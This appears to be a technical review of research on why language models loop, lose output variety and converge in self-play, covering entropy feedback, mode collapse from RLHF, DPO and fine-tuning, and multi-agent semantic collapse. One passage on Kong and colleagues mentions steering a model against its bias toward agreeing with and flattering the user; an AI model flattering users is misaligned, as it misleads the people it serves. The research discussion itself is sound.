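Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, also trace many loops to an impasse. Their test has 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles. They distinguish loops of statements from loops of digits.

Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. They appeared in 10.4% of responses from Qwen3-8B and 1.7% of those from its base model. Before such a loop, the model used words like "But" and "Wait" more often and returned to the same few ideas in different words. So the model may stop making progress well before its first verbatim repeat.

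A detector built on the models' internal states supports this. It typically flagged a loop about 35 to 50 sentences before the wording repeated, and it caught 64% to 76% of loops in the eight models tested. But it also flagged 24% to 34% of responses that never looped, which means many models circle for a while and then recover. The surge of "But" and "Wait" may only be a sign that the model is stuck, since nobody tested whether the loop would still form without those words.

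A digit loop can start without the model making a mistake. Some calculations require a run of identical digits, such as 0.0000, and the model can then keep repeating the digit. Base models, assistants and reasoning models all did this, even at a temperature of 1. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in 5% to 7% of responses overall, and almost all of those loops were digit loops.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The conflict is partly due to which models they group together. In Duan and colleagues' results, larger distilled Qwen models again loop less, with the rate falling from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models stay near 30% at every size, mainly because of digit loops. One distilled model based on Qwen3-8B looped only half as often as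 Qwen3-8B, so distillation does not always make looping worse.

### The same training data, but different fixed points

If training data alone decided whether a model loops, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga's census of models with a two-token context includes several trained on the same collection, The Pile. Each run starts from a random pair of tokens and repeats one rule:

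x(t+1) = the most likely token after x(t−1) and x(t)

There were 96 starting pairs per model. The census recorded where each run ended and whether it had reached a fixed point.

| Model | Ended at the most common endpoint | Ended on a fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 79% | 80% |
| Pythia 160M | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia 410M | 45% | 46% |
| Pythia 1B | 41% | 36% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 46% | 5% |
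| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 59% | 4% |

For six of these seven models, the most common endpoint was a line break. Pythia's runs stayed there, but GPT-Neo's did not. Vera Zúñiga therefore suggests that the training text determines where runs go, while something else about the model determines whether that endpoint is a fixed point.

The second half of this claim has better evidence. Pythia and GPT-Neo differ consistently over a wide range of sizes, so neither the training text nor the size can explain the difference. But a second comparison, of seven models trained on The Pile and matched for size, undermines the idea of a shared endpoint. Only three of them ended most often on a line break, while the other four ended most often on "time", "first", "side" and "The". A run that doesn't stay on its endpoint is cycling or still wandering, so the endpoint means less for GPT-Neo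 than for Pythia.

The census also tested the inflow theory. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint was in the top tenth of tokens for inflow, but it usually had less inflow than most tokens of similar frequency. The runs end on common words, and inflow adds nothing to the explanation.

The census also ran the models without a prompt, and adding one can change the result. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* placed the same nine-token piece of a table of contents before the fragment for different models. This raised the share of runs ending on a fixed point from 21% to 98% for Falcon3-1B, but lowered it from 43% to 2% for a version of Pythia 410M trained on text with near-duplicates removed. The contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo may therefore vanish or reverse under a prompt. Nobody has shown that a model with many fixed points in this test also loops more in ordinary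 text.

### What data, learning errors and decoding each contribute

In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.14, the loop needs all three causes. If the training data contained no easy step that led back, there would be nothing to repeat. If the student could recognise the right step, that step would have a probability of 0.7 and greedy decoding would take it. With sampling at temperature 1 instead of greedy decoding, the model would repeat itself at only 30% of its decisions.

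Loops don't always need all three causes. Digit loops can begin with a correct repetition and continue under sampling, and a teacher model can loop because of context that its student wrote. In most loops within a single text, though, each cause has a fairly clear role. The model learns from its training data which kinds of repetition are normal, errors in learning make one of them the most likely option at a difficult point, and greedy or low-temperature decoding picks that option every time. Errors in learning best explain why models loop at such different rates on the same problems with the same decoding.

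These experiments all used single texts, but two copies of a model talking to each other may start repeating messages for a similar reason, when many replies are possible but none stands out and agreeing with the last message is easy. To test this, researchers could stop a conversation just before its first repeated message, sample many replies, and check whether the repeat is the most common one while the other replies are spread across many different new ideas.

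## Does feeding text back drive a model towards predictable output?

One hypothesis is that a model's output becomes more predictable as the model conditions on it. A model trained to predict text should favour likely tokens, which make later tokens easier to predict, so entropy keeps falling. On this view, the near-empty messages that end many of Claude's conversations are what a fully predictable exchange looks like.

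The first step of this reasoning is doubtful, because learning to predict text is different from learning to produce predictable text. If the training text is a record of fair coin tosses, the model's average loss is lowest when it gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. A model that does this will produce tosses as random as the originals, however many of its own tosses are already in its context.

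### A perfect model would not narrow

The chain rule of probability extends the coin example to ordinary text. It splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has learned every factor exactly as it is in human writing, and the program samples at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens. The model then produces each possible text exactly as often as people do. Entropies add up in the same way:

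H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

The model's text is therefore as varied as human text at any length. Entropy per token may fall slightly as the context grows, because a longer context makes the subject and names clearer, but it falls by the same amount in human text.

This result applies to the model's texts as a whole. People sometimes write monotonous things, such as song choruses and multiplication tables, and a perfect model would write them as often as people do.

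Feeding a model's text back to it therefore doesn't make its output more predictable unless the model has errors, the sampling is sharpened, or the context has a monotonous natural continuation. Two copies of a model with nothing to discuss may well produce such a context. People rarely write 30 turns of a conversation that neither side can leave, and the most faithful continuation of a long exchange of goodbyes may be another goodbye.

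### Sampling decides which way the feedback pushes

The surprise of a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. At temperature 1, the average surprise of the sampled tokens equals the entropy, so the text is on average exactly as surprising as the model expects. Other settings break this balance. In the earlier example with four possible words, the entropy is 1.75 bits:

| Method | Average surprise (bits) | Difference from entropy |
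|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.18 | −32% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.47 | −16% |
| Temperature 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 1.99 | +14% |

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether an unsurprising token makes the next prediction more certain. They added tokens of different ranks to a fixed context and fitted a line to the results:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

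Here S is the surprise of the added token, H is the entropy before it and ΔH is the change in entropy after it. The slope a was positive, so unsurprising tokens lowered the entropy. At temperature 1 the first term averages zero, leaving only β, which was close to zero for a base model reading web text. Entropy should therefore stay level at temperature 1, fall at lower temperatures and rise at higher ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B behaved this way in 20 continuations at each temperature.

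The feedback is therefore real, but in a base model its direction depends on how tokens are sampled. For the assistant version of Llama, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this only at the start of a reply, where the first word often settles what kind of answer follows. The same drop can't continue at every token, because a steady fall of 20% per token would remove about nine-tenths of the entropy within ten tokens.

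### Base models drift towards disorder

Errors in a model could push entropy in either direction, but in early measurements it rose. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, reported that the entropy rate of GPT-2's long generations rose from 23.7 to 61.2. These figures must be perplexities, which express entropy as a number of equally likely options, because even a uniformly random choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has an entropy of only 15.6 bits. Converted to bits, the entropy rate rose from about 4.6 to 5.9 per token.

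*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same drift in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models received 128 tokens of an encyclopaedia article, a story or a computer program and generated continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the generated text got longer, while the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

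Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a model occasionally picks a token it has rarely seen in training. With that token in the context, it predicts badly and becomes more likely to pick another odd one. Language contains so many rare items that extra training data helps very little. They estimate that at a typical rate of improvement for prose, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data, though the error fell faster for code.

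In base models with full sampling, feedback tends to make text less predictable, contrary to the hypothesis. Neither study found that text became more predictable. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that predictability stayed level, but with only 20 continuations, they could easily have missed a slow decline.

Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy in Cao and colleagues' experiments, and the largest tuned models ended up with entropy that was too low. Both also increased the loss on human text, so the models became steadier by covering less of what people write. But these measurements are averages over whole texts, and a tuned model could have low entropy from the first token without becoming more predictable as it goes on.

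A conversation can also collapse into unpredictable output. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* reports that readable speech had a predictive entropy near zero, while most gibberish had much higher entropy, so low entropy isn't necessarily a sign of breakdown.

### Assistants are more certain about their own text

Assistant models make more confident predictions on text they generated. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five assistant models answer the same 20 questions, then measured the entropy of each model's predictions on all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This drop in entropy was roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token for models with about 70 billion. In Olmo 3 32B, the drop was essentially absent from the base version and first appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

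Llama 3.1 70B kept its advantage when its answers were labeled as user messages, as a copy's messages are in self-play. Self-play should therefore be more predictable than a conversation between different models, which fits the earlier observation that transcripts from mixed pairs compress less.

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this certainty could reinforce itself, with post-training making the model more confident and its tokens less surprising, which lowers entropy further. But their equation doesn't imply this at temperature 1. A more confident model produces less surprising tokens, but its entropy is lower by the same amount on average, so S − H still averages zero. The feedback would require a lower temperature or some further effect of post-training.

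None of these studies measured next-token entropy turn by turn while two copies of a model talked, which would be a direct test. The nearest evidence is the repetition reported in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025). Two different models responded to each other without instructions or shared memory, and many of the exchanges became repetitive. Each output was limited to 50 tokens, which left sentences unfinished, so the models were partly completing fragments.

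### Semantic collapse in groups of three

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment. Three named copies of a model were told that they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do anything they wanted. They saw recent messages and relevant older ones retrieved by a memory system. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were each run three times for 1,000 rounds. Including its shorter experiments, the paper covers ten models.

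Kong and colleagues report semantic collapse in these runs, with the vocabulary still growing. Several of their measures compare the beginning of the long runs with the end:

| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| New words per 100 words | 4.74 | 0.70 |
| Effective number of topics | 2.38 | 1.65 |
| Share of the leading topic | 71% | 84% |
| Effective number of meanings in ten snippets | 7.2 | 7.0 |

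An effective number counts categories according to how evenly the text is spread over them, so a text that is almost entirely about one subject scores close to 1. The decline in the topic figures is good evidence of narrowing because they come from word counts, without an embedding model, and the decline appeared for every number of topics the researchers tried. The number of meanings, which does use embeddings, barely changed.

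The growing vocabulary is weaker evidence than it seems, because a running total of different words can never go down. New words appeared about seven times less often by the end. They were still twice as common as they would have been if the same words had come in random order, so the text had not stopped changing.

The study's main measure is the distance in meaning between each block of ten rounds and the first block. This distance rose early in the run and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, where 0 would mean no difference. A constant distance doesn't prove that a conversation has narrowed, because the conversation could keep moving between topics that are equally far from the start. But the mix of topics also changed less from one block to the next late in the runs, so the conversations were probably settling as well as staying near their starting point.

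Each block also combines at least 30 messages into one embedding, so blocks that cover many subjects can have similar embeddings. To check the measure, Kong and colleagues had two other models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks. The ratings agreed well with the distances, so the measure is reasonable for coherent text.

### The gap between models and people starts at once

Kong and colleagues compared shorter stretches of the models' conversations with 2,000 discussion threads from Reddit. They measured how far each message was from the first one in its conversation:

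| Message | Reddit | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.407 |
| 92 | 0.748 | 0.458 | 0.290 |

The gap was largest at the second message, when there had been almost no time for feedback to build up. It then shrank, because the models moved away from their first message more than people did. Differences in message length explain only part of the overall gap. Most of the rest probably comes from how a model replies to any message and from Reddit threads having many participants.

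A second comparison gave people and models the same six questions and the same amount of text. In each set of 20 passages, the effective number of meanings was 11 for people and five for models. Between the early and late parts of the discussion, this number fell by about 0.3 for models and rose by 0.5 for people. Feedback could explain only this change over time, which is small compared with the difference of six between the groups throughout the discussion.

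### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues also tested 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds with three runs per condition:

| What changed | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperatures from 0 to 2; longer messages; a decoder that avoids resemblance to recent messages |
| Instructions and memory | Six other prompt designs; no long-term memory; retrieval of more varied memories |
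| Models | Three different models together; two "uncensored" fine-tunes; steering against flattery; reinforcement learning for variety |
| Set-up | One, five or ten agents; two other software frameworks; unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds |

None of the interventions reliably widened the range of meanings while keeping the text coherent. They may still have an effect, because three runs can be too few to detect even a large one. When Phi-4 ran in AutoGen, one of the other frameworks, its average distance from the opening rose by 0.20 from its usual value of about 0.17. Although the distance more than doubled, the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

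Some interventions also changed more than they needed to. The decoder that avoided recent content always took its highest-scoring token, whereas the ordinary runs sampled at random. That difference alone could explain why separate runs became more alike. One prompt asked for diverse ideas but also cast the agents as AI researchers in a brainstorming session, which gave every run the same subject.

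Phi-4's vocabulary was about 36 times as large at temperature 2 as at temperature 0, while the text's distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. But at temperature 2 the text had become fragments of words, code and several languages. An embedding model may give all such text nearly the same position, so the low distance probably reflects its failure to distinguish one piece of gibberish from another. Kong and colleagues don't conclude that higher temperatures generally reduce variety.

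Near-gibberish had the opposite effect on the scores in the reinforcement learning experiment. Each run repeated its own set of nonsensical words, which made the runs look very different. Kong and colleagues rightly didn't count this as an improvement, and the low scores at temperature 2 call for the same caution.

The inserted text also tests whether a conversation returns after a disturbance. Unrelated passages diverted GPT-4-mini's conversations for a while, but the conversations came back. This is some evidence for an attractor, but the researchers kept the passages out of the long-term memory, so most of the context that had shaped the conversation before the disturbance remained.

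A single agent has no partner to agree with or imitate, but its text also moved away from its opening and then levelled off, so the plateau can occur without a conversation.

### Is the cause intrinsic to autoregressive generation?

Kong and colleagues argue that the collapse is consistent with intrinsic properties of autoregressive generation. They reason that flattery cannot fully explain it, because conversations still narrowed after steering reduced Llama 3 8B's bias towards agreeing with the user by 58%, and that safety training cannot either, because conversations also narrowed in the two uncensored models.

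These results don't rule out post-training as a cause. The uncensored models refuse fewer requests, but their developers trained them for role-play and creative writing, which could narrow their output in other ways. Post-training also instils habits other than agreeing with the user. The five models in the long runs are all assistants, and the study doesn't report matching runs with a base model, which are needed to isolate the effect of post-training.

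The chain rule implies that a perfect model would keep all the variety of human text even though it produces one token at a time and feeds each one back. Narrowing therefore can't be intrinsic to that process. The cause has to involve what these models learned, how the program samples from them, or what text they are given to continue.

Kong and colleagues cite the loss of rare words as evidence for their mechanism. They chose common and rare words from the first 40 rounds of a 200-round run and checked which ones still appeared in the last ten. About 92% of the common words did, compared with only 17% of the rare ones.

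Rare words would mostly be missing even if the vocabulary had not narrowed. If a word comes up once every 40 rounds on average and never becomes rarer, its chance of appearing in any given ten rounds is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. That is close to the observed 17%, so the 17% figure needs to be compared with human conversation before it can count as evidence of collapse.

The researchers also replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B to examine its induction heads, the copying components described earlier. They found 759 places where a token had appeared before and had usually been followed by the same token. The model made that usual successor its top prediction 61% of the time, and its odds were typically about 50 times higher than those of other tokens that had followed in the past. The heads' attention to the usual successor also increased slightly over the conversation.

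Induction heads would probably behave much like this in any text with recurring phrases, and the analysis includes no human conversations. The researchers also didn't switch the heads off to see whether the range of meanings widened. In one intervention, they removed the long-term memory, and separate runs of GPT-4-mini became more alike, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a growing history narrows the conversation. The recent messages were still in the context, however, so the model could still have been copying from them.

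The study's compression test comes closer to the original hypothesis. Later blocks were easier to compress when the compressor had already read the earlier part of the same run. Earlier text from the same run helped more than text from another run of the same model, and this advantage grew slightly over time. This suggests that conversations become slightly more predictable from their own past.

### Why the data processing inequality is only an analogy

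Kong and colleagues compare their results with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If each state depends only on the one before it, information about the starting state can't increase:

I(S₀; Sₜ) ≤ I(S₀; Sₜ₋₁)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one state reveals about another. The researchers say this is a motivating analogy and doesn't show that collapse is unavoidable.

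One reason is that the theorem's condition doesn't hold if the state is just the latest message. An agent in round 300 can retrieve something from round 3, so information about the opening can return after a run of messages that didn't mention it. Treating the entire context and memory as the state would satisfy the condition, but that state may keep the opening text in full.

Even when the condition holds, a process can lose information about its start without losing variety. A well-shuffled deck of cards reveals nothing about its original order, yet it could be in any of 52! orders, the most variety possible. The theorem likewise allows a conversation to lose all trace of its opening and end up anywhere, but the conversations in this study stayed fairly close to where they began.

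Kong and colleagues mention another analogy, that a program and its input limit how complex the program's output can be. That limit applies to deterministic programs, but a model sampling at temperature 0.9 makes a random choice at every token, and each choice can add information that was in neither the model nor the prompt.

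## Does post-training create attractors or expose ones already in the base model?

Kong and colleagues' experiments did not settle the role of post-training. Preference training may create attractors by concentrating probability on a few kinds of answer, or post-training may only expose tendencies the base model already had.

### Why preference training could narrow a model's answers

RLHF usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the model from the previous stage. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, π(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise:

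Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, define a candidate:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the reward in terms of π* turns the objective into:

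β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the optimum is π*. DPO is designed to reach an optimum of the same form.

If several answers have the same reward, their probabilities are all multiplied by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. A reward that scores equally good answers equally would therefore not narrow the choice between them.

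Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that real rewards are not fair in this sense, because the people who rate answers favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes:

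π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences in probability between equally good answers, much as a low temperature does. Suppose three such answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

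Typicality bias is not the only way to lose variety. If β is 0.05, an answer that scores just 0.1 higher than the others gains a factor of e², or about 7.4:

| Case | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Raters favour familiar text (γ = 3) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| C scores 0.1 higher (β = 0.05) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.27 |

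*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes earlier work that also found that the penalty alone does not preserve the reference model's variety.

Typicality bias alone would leave the reference model's most likely answer ranked first, because raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order. A difference in reward, however, can promote an answer that the reference model rarely gave.

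*Verbalized Sampling* draws its evidence for the bias from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another.

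However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. Familiar wording may be easier to read, in which case the raters were rewarding a real merit.

We also can't determine γ from the estimates, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 times the average is 0.00285 times the total. With β at 0.05, γ would be about 1.06, compared with 12.4 if we put 0.57 straight into the formula. Even a γ of 1.06 has some effect, because long answers differ enormously in probability, but the effect is far smaller than the sharpening in the example.

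### The first reports of mode collapse

The discussion of mode collapse in language models began with a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022). It compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model, with the older base model davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time, saying that there is no one answer, even at a temperature of 1. It often assigned a probability above 99% to a single next token.

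Raising the temperature did not restore variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon became incoherent, but they followed the same template until then.

Janus also asked both models for a random number between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. The two models' rankings of the numbers looked unrelated. This suggests that typicality bias isn't the whole explanation, since sharpening would have turned the slight preference for 42 into a strong one. A reward for numbers that seem more random could produce the change, as in the last row of the table.

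Janus then applied something like the second test of an attractor by changing a few words in the middle of the answer about bugs and letting the model continue at temperature 0. The text first adapted to the change and then usually came back to the same conclusion, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. In one case the last sentence was identical to the original. Janus found no comparable attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. These were a few hand-picked examples, but they show a model returning to the same conclusion after a disturbance, at least within a single answer.

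The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus then learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different method, which turned out to be fine-tuning on samples that people had rated highly. This rules out RLHF as the cause in that model, but the raters' preferences could still be a cause, because their ratings determined which samples went into the training data.

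A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023), found that text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, did not settle on 97. On some prompts, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. The post suggests that the KL penalty may keep an RLHF model closer to its base than ordinary fine-tuning does.

However, reward training can create an attractor if it goes far enough. Janus recounts an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when a team there accidentally overtrained a model to produce positive text. Whatever story the model had to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model broke off the story and started a new one about a wedding. This model clearly passes the first test of an attractor, although the account is second-hand and the training was extreme.

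### Fine-tuning can widen variety as well as narrow it

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the distribution of its example answers, not to maximise a reward, so it should narrow the model's output only if those answers are less varied than what the model already produces.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

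C = Σ p(y)²

For the three-answer example, C is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 before sharpening and 0.64 after. Dividing the model's C by the C of the people it should imitate gives 1 when the two are equally varied and more than 1 when the model is less varied.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four assistant models on human answers to three large surveys. Before training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, the ratios for all four came close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. They also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model. A model that has learned the human distribution well therefore can't be much narrower or much more varied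 than the human answers.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Developers usually fine-tune assistants on text from other models rather than survey answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined the effect of such data using 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, summarising and story writing. The researchers used an embedding model to measure how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning.

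The Think line of Olmo 3 reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. The table shows how much each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

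The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think model rather than the base model, after the Think model's own SFT had already removed 62% of the variety. Further fine-tuning reduced the loss to 38%, so this stage widened the model's output, probably because the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources than the Think examples, which came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Skobelev and colleagues likewise found that SFT can increase or reduce variety.

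DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the Think model having little variety left to lose when DPO began. The reinforcement learning stages used no KL penalty, so the derivation above does not apply to them.

The 93% figure may understate how much reinforcement learning reduces variety, because these models also improved much less than the finished Think model. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the Think model, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They probably kept their variety partly because their answers had changed less.

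Losing some of the variety was an improvement, because it came from wrong answers, which differ from one another and from the right one. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on a programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

Variety of meaning fell more than variety of wording. In the Think line's stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in long conversations, where the vocabulary kept growing as the topics narrowed.

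Removing the reasoning step from the Think models did not restore the variety, so the narrowing must come mainly from the trained weights, not from reasoning before answering.

### Do base models already have favourites?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training reveals preferences the base model already had. They had Olmo 3 and another openly released family, Tülu 3, answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same question was already above 0.7 for most questions, and later stages raised it only a little. Questions that produced the most uniform answers after one stage also did so after the next.

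These results show that the answers converge before preference training begins, but none of them come from a base model. To separate what SFT adds from what it reveals, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they later tested or used the images they expected the model to favour. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five, it had a clear favourite that it could not have copied from the fine-tuning examples.

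The next experiment added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. The model's sixth choice, when used instead, appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt images from food, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, but their follow-up weakens this claim. When they repeated the food metaphor about time five to seven times in the training examples, the model did learn it. These repetitions made up less than 1% of a small training set. A real training set can contain millions of examples, and a developer's preferred phrases may recur thousands of times in it.

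They also looked for convergence in base models directly. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time", the base version of Llama compared time to various things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that sentence, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same prompt, Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3's did so in 76%.

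This is good evidence that a base model can converge without post-training, at least on some topics, though for hope the favourite image reached only 29% to 34%. It is weaker evidence that the convergence comes from ordinary human writing, because a base model may have learned these favourites from text written by assistants. Olmo 3's base training, for example, included instruction data, and web text now contains many chatbot answers.

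The favourites can also change during fine-tuning. The table compares Llama's most common images under the assistant prompt with those after the fine-tuning run that included the food metaphors:

| Topic | Base model with assistant prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | River (48%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Photograph (46%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (20%) |
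| Language | Bridge (21%) | Map (34%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Window (13%) |

The prompts differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, three of the five favourites changed, and the fine-tuned model was less uniform than the prompted base model on three topics. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several competing associations and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one appears in the output.

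### How far the two accounts conflict

Both studies find that answers have already converged after SFT, before any preference training. They differ on what DPO adds. Karouzos and colleagues report a 23% loss in the Instruct line, while Fortier and colleagues see only a modest shift. The tasks may explain the difference, since Karouzos and colleagues found the largest DPO losses in summarising and in reasoning about code, while Fortier and colleagues used open-ended questions. The studies also sampled at different temperatures, 0.6 and 1.

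They disagree more seriously about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues recommend training on answers from more sources, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied data would help much. The recovery in Olmo 3's Instruct line favours the first view, although both Olmo 3 lines ended with about the same variety.

A simple mixture of writers shows how post-training could expose a tendency already in the base model. Suppose the base model has learned that assistants compare time to a river in 90% of cases and other writers do in 10%. If assistants wrote a tenth of the relevant text, a prompt that doesn't indicate who is writing gives "river" a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Adding a phrase that only an assistant would write raises the probability to 90% without changing the model. Fine-tuning the model to always write as an assistant would also raise it to 90%.

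The base model's variety and the assistant's uniformity can therefore both be real. On this account, if SFT exposes an existing pattern, we would expect it to cause a large loss of variety, like the one Karouzos and colleagues measured.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the weights from post-training cause the narrowing. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they asked models to pick options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured how far 200 picks were from those probabilities. For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, the error grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so DPO added about as much error as SFT.

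Jang and colleagues then subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and added different amounts of the difference to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. The error rose with the amount added. For Qwen2.5 it was 0.20 with none of the difference, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times the difference. Extra training alone does not have this effect, since a version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on programming text sampled slightly better than the base model. But these results don't show whether the change in weights creates a new preference or makes the model write as an assistant more consistently.

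### The same checkpoints in conversation with themselves

All of these studies compare separate answers. The LessWrong post with the climbing conversation, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, also ran self-play at successive training stages of the larger Olmo 3 models, with one conversation for each of its five open-ended prompts.

After SFT, two copies of the Instruct model exchanged empty assistant phrases, such as thanks for the other's kind offer of help. Every conversation settled into an exact two-message cycle that began between turns 2 and 11. The Think line also looped during SFT. Early on, its copies repeated lists of an assistant's duties, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations ended in cycles that repeated whole paragraphs word for word.

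DPO made the conversations more varied. The Instruct copies now wrote programming tutorials, planned a festival and told a fantasy story in which the plot moved forward.

Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of five conversations had become what the post calls "zen", with leaf emoji and short lines about listening and waiting. It isn't obvious why rewarding correct answers would favour this style. But Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty to keep the model close to where it started, so the style may simply have drifted because it didn't affect the reward.

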